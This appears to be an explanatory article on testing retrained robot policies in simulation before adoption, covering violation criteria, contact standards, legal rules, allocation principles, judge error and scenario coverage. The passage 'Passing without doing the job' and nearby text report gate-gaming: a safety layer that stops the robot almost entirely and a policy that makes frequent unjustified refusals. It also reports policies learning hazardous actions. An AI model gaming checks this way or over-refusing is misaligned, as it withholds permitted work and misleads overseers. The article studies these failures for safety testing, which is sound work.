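# Testing retrained robot policies in simulation on ethically sensitive scenarios before they are adopted

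## What is an adoption gate, and why test a retrained robot in simulation?

Many robots now run a learned policy instead of rules that an engineer wrote line by line. A policy is a program, usually a large neural network, that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. Engineers train it by adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match good behaviour in example data. Developers often continue training after release, because they have new data from the field or because customers want the robot to do something new. Each round produces a new policy, which may behave worse than the old one in ways that nobody intended. An adoption gate is a test, with a rule fixed in advance, that determines whether the retrained version (the candidate policy) replaces the version now running on the robot (the incumbent policy).

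Developers can run the test in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot and everything around it would move and what the robot's cameras and other sensors would register. The test uses a batch of scenarios, each specifying a starting situation with its people, objects, task and rules. A trial is one run of a policy in one scenario.

A public batch of scenarios of about the right size already exists, although its makers built it to compare policies, not to vet updates. For *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 household tasks for a robot arm, such as closing a jar before lifting it. They ran each task in its base form and in four variants that each change one thing (the target object's colour, the wording of the instruction, the position of the objects, or the room), which gives 1,000 locked scenarios. The tested policies pick actions partly at random, so two trials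 in the same scenario can end differently. To account for this, they ran every scenario three times, for 3,000 trials per policy.

A violation is an outcome that is unacceptable under the gate's written criteria. A policy can complete its task and still commit a violation. The policies trained on Peng and colleagues' own demonstrations broke a safety rule in between 6 and 21% of the trials in which they reached the goal. The violation rate is the probability of a violation in a trial drawn from a stated population of scenarios.

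### A hospital robot

Suppose a hospital uses a wheeled robot to carry medicines, equipment and meals between wards, and the supplier retrains the robot's policy every month on the previous month's logs. Before each update, the supplier tests the candidate policy once in each of 1,000 simulated scenarios. The hospital accepts the candidate only if no trial contains a violation.

Humans are present in 400 of the scenarios. In one, a patient with a walking frame steps out of a side room two metres ahead of the robot while a nurse pushes a bed from the other direction. The trial counts as a violation if the robot touches anyone or passes less than half a metre from the patient at full speed.

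Another 300 concern allocating scarce resources. Two wards request the last infusion pump in the store, and the ward that asked second has a patient whom the hospital's priority list ranks as urgent. The robot commits a violation if it takes the pump to the ward that asked first.

The last 300 involve regulatory boundaries, where a law or an operating rule limits what the robot may do. For example, the robot arrives with a controlled painkiller, and a visitor without a staff badge asks for it. It is a violation if the compartment opens.

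### The procedure

The supplier first freezes the candidate by stopping training and storing the exact file, so that the robot later runs the same policy that was tested. *RoboLineage* (2026), a record-keeping system for successive versions of a robot policy, links each evaluation trial to the candidate, its parent policy, the training dataset and the robot's profile. The release record also includes a hash of the policy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

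The supplier then runs the whole batch. It can also run the incumbent policy from the same starting states to see what the retraining changed. *Learning to Compose* (2026) describes this comparison for a robot system that revises its own control code. The parent and candidate versions start from matched states, so a difference in their results is less likely to come from a lucky starting position.

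Scoring follows. Each trial gets a verdict under the written criteria, violation or no violation, and the supplier keeps the recording.

Next, the team sets the rule for passing, before it sees any test results. Suppose the hospital robot's candidate policy delivers 15% faster but has two violations in 1,000 trials, both of which look a bit like simulator glitches. A team that can still choose its pass mark at this point will probably find a reason to allow two violations. In *Learning to Compose*, the developers fix the regression tasks, the required improvements and the permitted losses at the start of each round of revision.

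The rule can compare the candidate with the incumbent or hold it to an absolute standard. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) uses a comparative rule. The candidate and incumbent each run 30 fresh episodes, and the candidate goes into service only if its mean reward (a running score of how well the task is going) stays within 10% of the incumbent's. A comparative rule can allow slow decline. If every monthly candidate scored just under 10% below the one before it, every update would pass, but performance would be down by about 70% after a year. The hospital's rule of no violations prevents this kind of drift because it holds every candidate to the same standard.

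The gate ends with a decision on whether to put the candidate into service. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a working gate that follows this pattern. The deployed policy stays available as a fallback while the candidate is evaluated, a verifier checks that skills adopted with earlier candidates still work, and the system reverts to the deployed policy if the candidate misses any requirement. *RoboLineage* allows four outcomes (deploy, hold, roll back, collect more data) and leaves the last step to a human operator. Keeping the deployed policy also carries risk. If the supplier retrained the robot to fix a known fault, rejecting the candidate leaves that fault in place for another month.

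The obvious alternative to a gate is to install every update and roll back the bad ones. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* compared the two approaches by deliberately feeding damaged versions into the update cycle. The gate stopped all of them, but the damage was large enough (a loss of 16 to 36% against a 10% threshold) that a perfect score was close to guaranteed, so the result doesn't show how well a gate would catch subtle damage. Rollback started only after deployed performance had fallen more than 15% below its recent level. The same delay would matter in the hospital, because a delivery robot running a bad update could injure a patient before the update was undone.

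### Why last month's pass does not carry over

A pass is evidence only about the set of weights that was tested. Retraining can change all of a neural network's weights at once, because the network generally isn't divided into separate parts like ordinary software, where an engineer can rewrite the route planner without touching the braking code. Training fits the network to the data it receives, so if the new month's logs contain few patients with walking frames, nothing in the procedure preserves the robot's earlier behaviour towards them. Engineers call the loss of previously learned behaviour catastrophic forgetting.

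Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured forgetting on physical robot arms. They trained π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a policy that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements), on five single-arm tasks in sequence. They scored each task from 0 to 100, with partial credit for intermediate steps. A policy trained only to hang a cup on a rack scored 97.5, but the policy trained in sequence scored 0 on that task after training on three more. Scores on the first four tasks fell by an average of 81 points between when the policy learned each task and the end of the sequence. In a sequence of five two-arm tasks, the average fall was 68.6 points. The newest task scored 85 and 93.3 in the two sequences, so a developer who tested only that task would have missed the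 forgetting.

A simulated experiment in *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) had a similar result. After further training, the success rate reached 93% on the new tasks but fell from 90.8% to 16.6% on the earlier ones, including six on which it fell to zero.

Retraining does not always cause losses on this scale. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) argues that large pretrained policies retain old skills fairly well. Zhu and colleagues doubt that such findings carry over to physical robots, because the simulated test tasks resemble one another and may overlap with the pretraining data. In their own set-up, mixing stored demonstrations of the old tasks into one training batch in five raised the final average to 97.2 and eliminated the forgetting. With old material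 in only one batch in twenty, earlier tasks still lost about 21 points. The damage therefore depends on details of the training recipe, and a supplier who uses a good one has reason for optimism but still has to test the retrained policy.

Settings outside the network's weights also affect performance. Zhu and colleagues scaled the network's outputs to arm movements, and got the best results when they used the same scaling numbers for the whole sequence of tasks. Results were worse when the numbers varied from task to task. Freezing the candidate therefore has to include such settings as well as the network.

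All of this concerns lost skill, and an arm that can no longer hang a cup is useless more than dangerous. Two other experiments come closer to safety. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned four existing policies on demonstrations that contained only safe behaviour, and they had tested three of the four before the fine-tuning as well. Among those three, the violation rate fell for π0.5, from 22.3 to 17.5%, but rose for the other two, from 16.7 to 23.8% for π0 and from 16.8 to 37.3% for SmolVLA. The explanation is a simple product:

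$$\text{violation rate} = P(\text{robot touches a task object}) \times P(\text{violation} \mid \text{it touches one})$$

Training lowered the second factor for all three policies, but it also roughly doubled the first, because the original policies often did nothing at all. For two of the three, the increase in the first factor outweighed the decrease in the second, so their product rose. The original policies did not work well either, completing under 2% of their tasks, but a person standing next to the robot is exposed to the product of both factors.

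In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of scenarios that call for the same movement, one harmless and one hazardous. They trained four policies on only the harmless versions and tested them early and late in training. As the policies got better at the harmless tasks, they also completed more of the hazardous ones. An early version of π0 poured a flammable liquid over a heat source in 1% of trials, and the final version did so in 31%. Its training had not included that instruction, but the general skill it had gained was enough to carry it out. A test of ordinary deliveries or pouring would have shown only improvement.

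### Reasons for simulating

The first reason to test in simulation is that no one gets hurt. When Chen and colleagues repeated part of their study on a real arm, they used a soft mannequin in place of the baby, a power strip disconnected from the mains, and an unlit cigarette, and they kept a supervisor within reach of an emergency stop during every trial. The arm, trained only on harmless tasks, completed the hazardous handover to the mannequin in 82% of trials. A hospital could not run 400 such scenarios a month with actual patients.

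Simulation also lets the supplier test situations that rarely arise. Two wards may compete for the last infusion pump only a few times a year, and if the supplier waited for that to happen, it would learn about a policy it had long since replaced. In the simulator, someone writes the scenario once, and the supplier can test every later candidate on it.

Simulation also makes tests easier to repeat, since real trials never start from quite the same position twice. Peng and colleagues stored a snapshot of each starting state so that all policies began from identical positions, though small differences remained in how the simulator drew the images.

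Testing in simulation also saves time. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) illustrate ordinary practice in *DexDICE*, where they compared five ways of training a wheeled robot to drive to a goal past two obstacles. They first tested the policies in a two-dimensional simulator, with motion calibrated from logs of human driving and a layout that matched the real arena. Each method got 250 simulated trials, made up of 50 trials for each of five training runs with different random seeds, with small random shifts in the starting position. They then ran each method's validated checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) ten times on the real robot. A trial could last up to 50 seconds, so doing the 250 trials on the real robot would have taken up to three and a half hours of driving per method, not counting the time needed to return the robot to the start after each trial.

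The stage was a validation and not yet a gate, because the protocol lists what Seo and colleagues measured but gives no threshold that a policy had to meet. If the checkpoint used on the robot came from one of the five training runs, only 50 of the 250 trials tested that policy. Completing the simulated trials also did not guarantee safety on the real floor, where four of the five methods spent some of their time closer than 65 cm to an obstacle, which Seo and colleagues count as a safety violation.

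### What a pass leaves open

Suppose the hospital's candidate completes all 1,000 trials without a violation. Someone who wants to rely on that result needs to find out three separate things.

The tests might not cover the right things. The batch might contain no scenario in which a child runs after the robot, or the criteria might not count blocking a fire door as a violation. Running more trials of the same scenarios would not fix either problem.

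Too few trials can miss rare violations. A policy that commits a violation once in every 2,000 trials on average has about a 61% chance of completing 1,000 trials without one. A batch with no violations therefore supports only an upper confidence bound on the violation rate, not a rate of zero.

The result may not hold outside the simulator, because the real corridor may have hazards that the simulated one lacks, such as a wet patch by the kitchen or a glass door that the robot's laser scanner can't detect.

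## What counts as a violation, and who decides?

Before the hospital can count violations, someone has to write criteria for deciding, from the recording of any trial, whether one occurred. The easiest criteria to write are for how the robot moves near people, since the simulator already computes distances, speeds and forces. Legal rules are harder because they have exceptions. Allocation is hardest, because people who agree on every fact can still disagree about who should get the last infusion pump.

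### Limits on contact, distance and speed

Standards for industrial robots already set numerical limits on contact with people. The main standard is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The Robot Report reports that its latest revision absorbs ISO/TS 15066, formerly a separate document on robots that work beside people. That document listed contact limits for 29 places on the body.

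The second part of the revised standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, limits both force and pressure, according to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions. Force limits usually apply to broad contact, such as with a padded robot arm. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, because pressure is force divided by contact area. A push of 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag, produces 5 newtons per square centimetre over 10 cm², but 50 newtons per square centimetre through an edge of 1 cm². The standard also distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a body part that cannot get away (such as a hand against a door frame), from transient contact, in which the robot only pushes the body part aside.

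To apply such limits, the simulator has to log the force over time, the contact area, the body part touched and whether that part was free to move. If the simulated patient is a single upright cylinder, the batch cannot test for clamping because there is no hand to clamp.

The limits come partly from experiments on people. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes how the German accident insurers' association collected injury data from the literature and worked with the University of Mainz to map human pain thresholds, which researchers measured by pressing a small angular plunger against the body. These thresholds are a doubtful guide for a hospital, because a frail patient may bruise easily and a painless push can still knock over someone leaning on a walking frame. The hospital's own criterion, which counts any touch as a violation, is stricter and probably right for its corridors.

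The supplier must also determine which standard applies. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (ISO 13482) covers personal and professional use but excludes industrial and medical applications. In June 2026 its second edition, which will replace the 2014 edition, was a final draft awaiting approval. A robot that carries meals appears to be a service robot, but the supplier should check whether carrying medicines changes that.

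ISO is also drafting contact limits for machinery in general. The draft, *Safety of machinery — Mechanical limit determination for physical contacts*, allows at most 0.18 joules per square centimetre in its mildest group of impacts. A 60 kg robot moving at 1 m/s has 30 joules of kinetic energy. If all of that energy went into a patient over 100 cm² of contact, the patient would absorb 0.3 joules per square centimetre, which is above that limit. At half the speed, the figure would be 0.075, which is within it.

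Distance and speed belong in one criterion, because a faster robot needs more room to stop. DGUV makes a similar point about robot arms, where speed monitoring normally has to allow for the system's reaction time. Suppose a person walks straight towards the robot. The gap it needs in order to stop before they meet is

$$d = v_r t + \frac{v_r^2}{2b} + v_h\left(t + \frac{v_r}{b}\right)$$

where $v_r$ is the robot's speed, $v_h$ the person's speed, $t$ the reaction time and $b$ the braking rate. The first two terms are the distance the robot covers while reacting and braking, and the last is the distance the person covers meanwhile. With a robot at 1 m/s, a patient at 0.5 m/s, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², the gap is 1.3 metres. At half the robot's speed it is about 0.58 metres.

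The hospital's criterion looks too weak. It counts a violation only if the robot passes within half a metre at full speed, so passing at 0.8 metres is not a violation, even if the robot could not have stopped had the patient turned towards it. A better criterion compares the actual gap with $d$ at every moment of the trial.

Whoever writes the verdict program should also check what each number in it measures. The robot system in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* had a limit of 20 newtons, but the code compared this limit with the size of the commanded movement multiplied by 15. The code never used contact force, so the limit acted as a second speed limit.

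### Turning a legal rule into a condition

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents nine rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. Each is a SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rule, which sets a default duty followed by exceptions: IF a condition holds, THEN the robot must do something, UNLESS a further condition holds, IN WHICH CASE it must do something else.

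Their legal rule concerns patients' data. When someone asks for a patient's training or medical data, the robot must share it, unless the patient has not consented or the person asking is not authorised. In that case the robot must withhold the data and explain why. The verdict then follows from four facts about the trial:

- If the patient consented and the person is authorised, it is a violation to withhold the data.
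- If either condition fails, it is a violation to share the data or to refuse without an explanation.

A robot that turns everyone away therefore breaks this rule too, because sharing is a duty whenever no exception applies.

The order of the exceptions matters more than it might seem. Suppose the hospital writes this rule for its controlled painkiller:

```
IF a person asks for the painkiller THEN open the compartment
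UNLESS the person has no valid staff badge
  IN WHICH CASE keep it closed AND explain why
UNLESS the pharmacy has recalled the batch
  IN WHICH CASE keep it closed AND alert the pharmacy
```

In De Sanctis and colleagues' version of the format, the exceptions are nested, so the second counts only if the first also holds. For example, if a nurse with a valid badge asks for a recalled batch, the badge exception does not apply, so the program never reaches the recall exception and the rule requires the robot to open the compartment. The hospital should put the recall in its own rule, with a matching condition in the painkiller rule. De Sanctis and colleagues use nesting on purpose in an exercise rule, where the robot reacts to a patient's physical problems only after it has tried encouragement. They leave severe problems to other parts of the robot's software.

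The team validated the rules by interviewing four academic experts one at a time, asking whether each rule was correct and properly labelled and whether any were missing. They revised the set between interviews. The experts mostly approved but suggested clearer wording, and one proposed a new rule for patients who complain of tiredness during exercise. On the data rule, two experts thought the consent exception protected the patient's autonomy, while another saw it as a legal requirement that did nothing to promote autonomy. The team sided with the latter, which changed the recorded reason but not what the robot must do.

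The team recruited the four experts by convenience. All four work in fields related to computer science and had published on SLEEC rules. Their approval is decent evidence that the rules are clear and consistent, but a hospital would also want a lawyer, a pharmacist and some patients to read them.

De Sanctis and colleagues then tested the software that applies the rules. It selected the correct duty in all 750 cases with randomly chosen conditions. The researchers had derived the correct answers from the same rules and fed in the conditions directly, bypassing the robot's sensors. The result therefore shows that a program can apply such rules faithfully, but not whether the rules are good or whether a robot could tell who is authorised. The sensor problem matters less for scoring a simulated trial, because the scenario's writer specified who has a badge.

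### Allocation depends on a principle

At two o'clock the delivery robot is free, and two wards have requested it. Ward A's request came five minutes ago and is for one patient, whose urgency score on the hospital's priority list is 9 out of 10. Ward B has been waiting 40 minutes and has three patients, who score 4 each. Whichever ward is served second will wait another 20 minutes.

Under a need-first rule, the robot goes to the most urgent patient, on ward A. Under an equal-share rule, applied here to waiting time, it goes to ward B. A rule of greatest total benefit requires a measure of harm. If each minute of delay causes a patient as many points of harm as their urgency score, serving A first causes 3 × 4 × 20 = 240 points of harm on ward B, and serving B first causes 9 × 20 = 180 points on ward A, so the robot should go to B.

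| Rule | What it compares | Who comes first | What would reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need first | Highest urgency score on each ward | A (9 against 4) | A patient on B who scores 10 |
| Equal share | Time already waited | B (40 minutes against 5) | A longer wait on A than on B |
| Greatest total benefit | Points lost to further delay | B (180 lost, not 240) | Two patients on B, not three |

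A robot that goes to ward A follows the need-first rule but violates the other two. The total-benefit answer changes if one patient on ward B goes home. It also depends on a score of 8 being exactly twice as bad as a score of 4, which may be false if the hospital designed the list only to rank patients.

A simulator can't determine which rule is right. The hospital chose need-first when it decided that the last infusion pump must go to the ward with the urgent patient, and someone with authority over patient care should be responsible for that decision. If the staff can't agree on a rule, the hospital could count violations only in cases where all three rules give the same answer. For example, if ward B had the most urgent patient, the longest wait and the most to lose, taking the pump to ward A would be wrong under all three.

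A supplier might let a large language model make these choices, since such models increasingly do the planning for social robots. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) tested how GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite allocate help. They wrote nine scenarios, covering care, education and public services, in which a robot must choose which side to help first. The sides differ in number, age or social status. In one scenario, a chief executive and a homeless patient compete for a rehabilitation session.

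Ng and Kasneci ran each scenario in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico, with four prompt styles and 100 repetitions, for a total of 57,600 decisions. They compared the results with the Moral Machine Experiment, in which about 2.3 million people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Those answers rank countries by how strongly people favour, for example, the young over the old. Ng and Kasneci tested whether the models' choices ranked the four countries in the same order, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, 0 no relation and −1 complete reversal. The overall score was 0.086. Mistral Large scored highest, at 0.315.

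About 31% of the results for English and 32% for Spanish both tracked the country ranking and leaned the same way as the population, compared with 19% for Chinese and 17% for Japanese. In choices between many and few, almost half of the results were identical for all four countries. GPT-4o nearly always favoured the lower-status person in many of the care runs, and always favoured the higher-status person in many of the service runs. Only prompts that described the local tendency consistently improved the ranking, but those descriptions came from the same benchmark and so partly gave away the answer.

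A low score here does not mean that a model chose wrongly. Ng and Kasneci say that the benchmark describes preferences rather than prescribing them, and that helping someone first differs from sparing someone's life. A hospital that forbids staff to consider social status would want a model to ignore status and give the same answers in all four countries. GPT-4o's switch between care and services is more worrying for a gate, because it suggests that the model applies different principles in different settings without anyone having chosen them. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

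### Who scores the trials

Written rules work well for verdicts that depend on logged facts, such as whether the compartment opened, but less well for a duty like explaining a refusal. A program can check that the robot spoke, but someone or something has to judge whether a frightened visitor would understand why the compartment stayed shut.

People are the obvious judges, but they often disagree or cannot decide. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) asked 100 members of the public and 22 ethics experts whether deception was acceptable when an older adult was learning to sort pills and when a child was playing a board game. The experts answered under several formal ethical theories, and replied "uncertain" in 22% of their answers about the pills and 38% of those about the game. When the older adult and the child had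 each made one mistake, only one of the six viewpoints (the ethics of care) showed a statistically significant difference between the two settings. When both were doing badly, five of the six did, with deception judged less acceptable for the pills. A panel's verdict can thus depend on which theory its members apply and on how severe the case is. The gate also needs a rule for "uncertain" answers, such as sending the case to a second panel and holding the candidate back in the meantime.

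Human judges can also depart from the rule they are supposed to enforce. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, trained a driving policy on 200 descriptions of unavoidable collisions in which it could keep course, swerve left or swerve right. One version of the policy was meant to minimise casualties. When its training used the preferences of two human raters, it chose the action with the fewest casualties in only 42.5% of test scenarios. It peaked at 90.3% when trained directly on a programmed reward, without the raters.

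Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most lives. That may be part of the explanation, but the policy trained with the raters never swerved left, although that was correct in half of the 200 scenarios. A preference for self-sacrifice doesn't obviously explain why the policy avoided left and not right. The team also reports that the model of the raters' preferences overfitted, meaning it learned noise in a small set of judgments. Two raters are too few to separate these explanations. A different pair of people labelled the scenarios according to the written rules, and the team did not record how often those two agreed, so the reliability of the labels is also unknown.

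Language models could score 1,000 recordings overnight, which no human panel will do every month. Ng and Kasneci's audit gives reason to expect that a model's verdicts on fairness could shift with the language or the setting. It doesn't give an error rate for judging, because the models it tested were choosing whom to help, not scoring someone else's choice. The supplier should therefore test the model directly on recordings whose correct verdict is already known.

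Suppose that such a check finds that the judge misses 10% of violations. If $p$ is the true violation rate, $q$ the share of violations that the judge misses and $f$ the share of clean trials that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

$$m = (1 - q)\,p + f\,(1 - p)$$

If the true violation rate is 1% and the judge misses 10% of violations but raises no false alarms, the measured rate is 0.9%. The supplier can correct for this by dividing the measured rate by 0.9, and should do the same to any upper confidence bound. If the judge also flags 1% of clean trials, the measured rate rises to 1.89%, nearly double the true rate, and the false alarms mask the misses.

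If the judge misses 10% of violations and its misses are independent, a gate that tolerates no violations will pass a candidate with one violation in the batch one time in ten, and a candidate with three one time in a thousand. But misses may well cluster. Suppose the judge misses every case in which the robot blocks a fire door but catches all other violations, and the fire door cases make up a tenth of the violations used to check it. Its miss rate is still 10%, but a candidate whose only fault is blocking fire doors passes every time. The supplier therefore needs a separate miss rate for each kind of violation.

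False alarms can make the same gate unusable. If the judge wrongly flags one clean trial in a thousand, a flawless candidate would pass only about 37% of the time. People can correct false alarms by reviewing every flagged recording, but to find violations the judge missed, they also have to review a random sample of the recordings it cleared.

### Passing without doing the job

A bad policy can pass even when every verdict is accurate, if the criteria reward the wrong behaviour. A robot that stays in its charging bay could pass a gate that counts only harmful actions, because it never touches anyone or opens its compartment.

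*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* describes a governance layer, a program that checks each command before a simulated robot arm carries it out. Its developers ran each of six tasks 50 times with the layer on and 50 times with it off, and injected unsafe commands such as excessive speed. The layer removed between 98.2% and 100% of the violations on the five tasks that used a single arm, but the success rate with the layer on was 0% on all six tasks.

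The layer's developers had placed a forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace. Whenever the arm came within 8 cm of that zone, the layer stopped the robot by replacing the entire command with zeros. On the five single-arm tasks, it replaced at least 97.9% of commands. The original test's results all looked good because it recorded violations, blocked commands and computing time but not task success.

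The zeros for task success are weaker evidence than they appear. Success was already 0% with the layer off on all five single-arm tasks, and untrained modules were driving the arm on four of them. Only the sixth task, in which two arms insert a peg into a hole, had any successes with the layer off. Its success rate fell from 2% to 0% with the layer on, a difference of one run out of 50. Violations on that task fell by just 34.9% because the layer monitored only one of the two arms. The discarded commands are more convincing because they show that a violation count can fall almost to zero when the robot has nearly stopped moving.

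Refusing too often is a milder form of the same problem. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) built a simulated benchmark in which a robot receives commands, some of them risky. It can obey, refuse, ask for clarification or suggest an alternative. A policy that always obeyed caused harm on 70.2% of risky commands. A simple rule that refused whenever the estimated risk was too high cut this to 25.8%, with 10.6 refusals per episode, of which 91% were justified. A learned policy caused harm on only 0.5%, but it refused 19.2 times per episode, and 78% of its refusals were justified. It therefore made roughly four unjustified refusals per episode, compared with one for the simple rule. In a hospital, some of these refusals would delay painkillers requested by nurses with valid badges.

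The benchmark also included a survey of 54 people, mostly young adults in Ukraine, about robots that received dangerous orders. Their average trust rating, on a seven-point scale, was 2.84 for robots that obeyed and above 6 for robots that refused and either expressed concern or suggested something safer. Every order in the survey was clearly risky, so the ratings don't show how people react when a robot refuses without good reason.

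Kuzmenko and Shvai count obeying a risky command as unsafe only if harm follows, and the chance of harm is set in the simulator. In their stress tests that chance ranged from 10% to 95%, so the same reckless choices could produce a violation rate more than nine times as high in one test as in another. A hospital that wants to catch reckless driving should count near misses as violations too.

A constant answer can also earn a perfect score. Mbrice and colleagues trained a second version of their driving policy on what they call a Kantian rule, which forbids the car from ever swerving. The correct answer in all 200 scenarios was to keep course, and the policy learned to do so. They rightly treat this as a check that the training software works, not as evidence of ethical reasoning, since a policy that ignored its input would have scored just as well. Even when the correct answer varies, a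 constant answer can beat a trained policy. Always swerving left would have matched the fewest-casualties rule in half of the 200 scenarios, while the policy trained with human raters achieved 42.5% in testing.

If everyone who asks for the painkiller in the hospital's regulatory scenarios lacks a badge, a robot with a jammed compartment would pass them all. If the supplier instead gives the person a valid badge in 150 of the 300 scenarios and changes nothing else, a robot that never opens the compartment fails those 150, and one that always opens it fails the other 150. The corridor scenarios can be paired in the same way, with some in which the robot must stop for a person and others in which the way is clear and it must carry on. The criteria also need deadlines, which SLEEC rules can express, because without them a robot that moves far too slowly would never technically fail to deliver.

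The pass rule needs a minimum task success rate as well as the limit on violations. The hospital might require successful delivery in 95% of the scenarios where delivery is safe and lawful. It should set this minimum separately for each kind of scenario, since a robot that refuses every request for painkillers but delivers every meal could still meet a single overall minimum. Ordinary failures, such as giving up behind a parked bed, should count against the minimum and not as violations. Otherwise, a rule that allows no violations would reject almost every candidate. If a late or refused delivery could injure a patient, the hospital should write that case into the violation criteria.

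Before testing any candidate, the supplier should also score some runs it knows are good, such as deliveries in which a person steers the simulated robot correctly. If a correct delivery is scored as a violation, the supplier has to fix the criteria before testing candidates. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* recommends a similar check for its governance layer. That check would have exposed the forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace.

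## How should the scenarios be chosen?

Written criteria determine how to score a trial, but the supplier can find violations only in situations that the batch includes. Far more than 1,000 situations can arise in a hospital, so the supplier has to choose which to include. Coverage is how much of the range of relevant situations the batch represents. To measure it, the supplier first needs a description of that range.

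Ordinary software testing has measures based on the program, such as the share of its code that the tests run. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) explains why these are little help with robots. If a vehicle's software has no logic for overtaking an over-wide vehicle, a measure based on the code won't show that this situation needs testing, and neither will the written requirements if they don't mention it. Code coverage is even less useful for a learned policy, because almost every trial runs all the network code. Testers therefore describe the robot's surroundings instead.

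### Factors, levels and combinations

A factor is a feature of the scenario that can vary, and its levels are the values testers choose for it. All combinations of levels make up the scenario space. *RoboVAST* (2026) specifies robot tests this way, varying and combining elements such as the environment, the task and the robot's configuration.

Suppose the hospital describes a corridor encounter using four factors, each with three levels: the person (a nurse, a child or a patient with a walking frame), the distance at which the person appears (4, 2 or 1 metres), the lighting (bright, dim or glare from a window) and the urgency of the delivery (routine, urgent or emergency). That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. The supplier could run all 81, but ten such factors would give 59,049 combinations.

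A weaker requirement is pairwise coverage, under which every pair of levels from two different factors has to appear together in at least one scenario. The four factors form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, which makes 54 in total. Each scenario contains six of them, so at least nine scenarios are necessary. These nine are enough:

| Scenario | Person | Distance | Lighting | Urgency |
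|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nurse | 4 m | Bright | Routine |
| 2 | Nurse | 2 m | Dim | Emergency |
| 3 | Nurse | 1 m | Glare | Urgent |
| 4 | Patient | 4 m | Dim | Urgent |
| 5 | Patient | 2 m | Glare | Routine |
| 6 | Patient | 1 m | Bright | Emergency |
| 7 | Child | 4 m | Glare | Emergency |
| 8 | Child | 2 m | Bright | Urgent |
| 9 | Child | 1 m | Dim | Routine |

The batch covers only a third of the combinations of three factors. There are four ways to pick three of the four factors, each with 27 combinations of levels, for a total of 108. Each scenario contains four of these, so the nine scenarios contain 36. Suppose the candidate policy drives faster on emergency deliveries and then can't stop for a child who appears one metre ahead. The batch has a child at one metre (scenario 9), a child during an emergency (scenario 7) and an emergency with someone at one metre (scenario 6), but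 never all three together, so the policy passes. Covering every three-way combination takes 27 scenarios.

Coverage of this kind is a simple fraction:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{required combinations that appear in the batch}}{\text{required combinations that are possible}}$$

Some combinations can't occur, such as a left turn on a straight road. *ComOpT* (2021), a scenario generator for self-driving cars, excludes these. It then chooses each new scenario to cover as many as it can of the possible combinations that earlier scenarios missed.

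*WM-Cov* (2026) computes coverage for single factors and selected pairs of factors in driving simulations, then combines the results into one weighted average. An average can hide a serious gap, since a batch could score 95% even if none of its emergency scenarios included a child. A list of what is missing would be more useful to the hospital. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) lists every class of scenario that never occurred in recorded test drives.

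The supplier should count combinations from the trial recordings, not the scenario files, because a planned event may never happen. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changed the scene mid-task, when a robot arm came close to its target. In roughly 3 to 12% of cases, depending on the policy, the arm never got that close or the trial ended before the policy received a new observation. Similarly, if a delivery robot gives up at the start of a corridor, it never meets the child waiting at the far end, so the trial provides no evidence about how the robot behaves around children.

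### Which factors and levels to list

Testing every combination of the listed factors can miss failures caused by a factor that isn't on the list. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied seven factors in simulated tasks for robot arms. The policy π0 succeeded in 94.2% of the original tasks. Its success rate fell to 79.6% when they changed the lighting, 15.8% when they moved the camera and 6.6% when they changed the arm's starting pose. The hospital's four factors include lighting but nothing about the robot itself, although a bed could easily knock its camera out of line.

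Their results on instructions also show that a batch can vary a factor without testing much. Rewording the instructions did relatively little harm to most of the policies, but a policy can tolerate rewording because it largely ignores the instructions. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instructions, the success rate of a policy called OpenVLA-OFT hardly changed on one set of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the policy often still went for the original object. A hospital batch that only rewords "take this to ward A" would miss this fault. It also needs scenarios that look the same but have ward B as the correct destination.

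Levels are difficult to choose when a factor is continuous. Testers usually divide the range into classes and assume that the policy behaves similarly throughout each class. For distance, a natural boundary is the 1.3-metre stopping gap calculated earlier for a robot at full speed, so testing at 1.2 and 1.4 metres would probably reveal more than testing at 2 and 4. But learned policies can behave very differently within a single class. Zhang and colleagues used two versions of each kind of event, such as two different camera shifts. Every policy's success differed by 12 points or more between the two versions of at least one kind of event, and the largest difference was 36.4 points. The two versions used different starting scenes, which may explain part of these differences.

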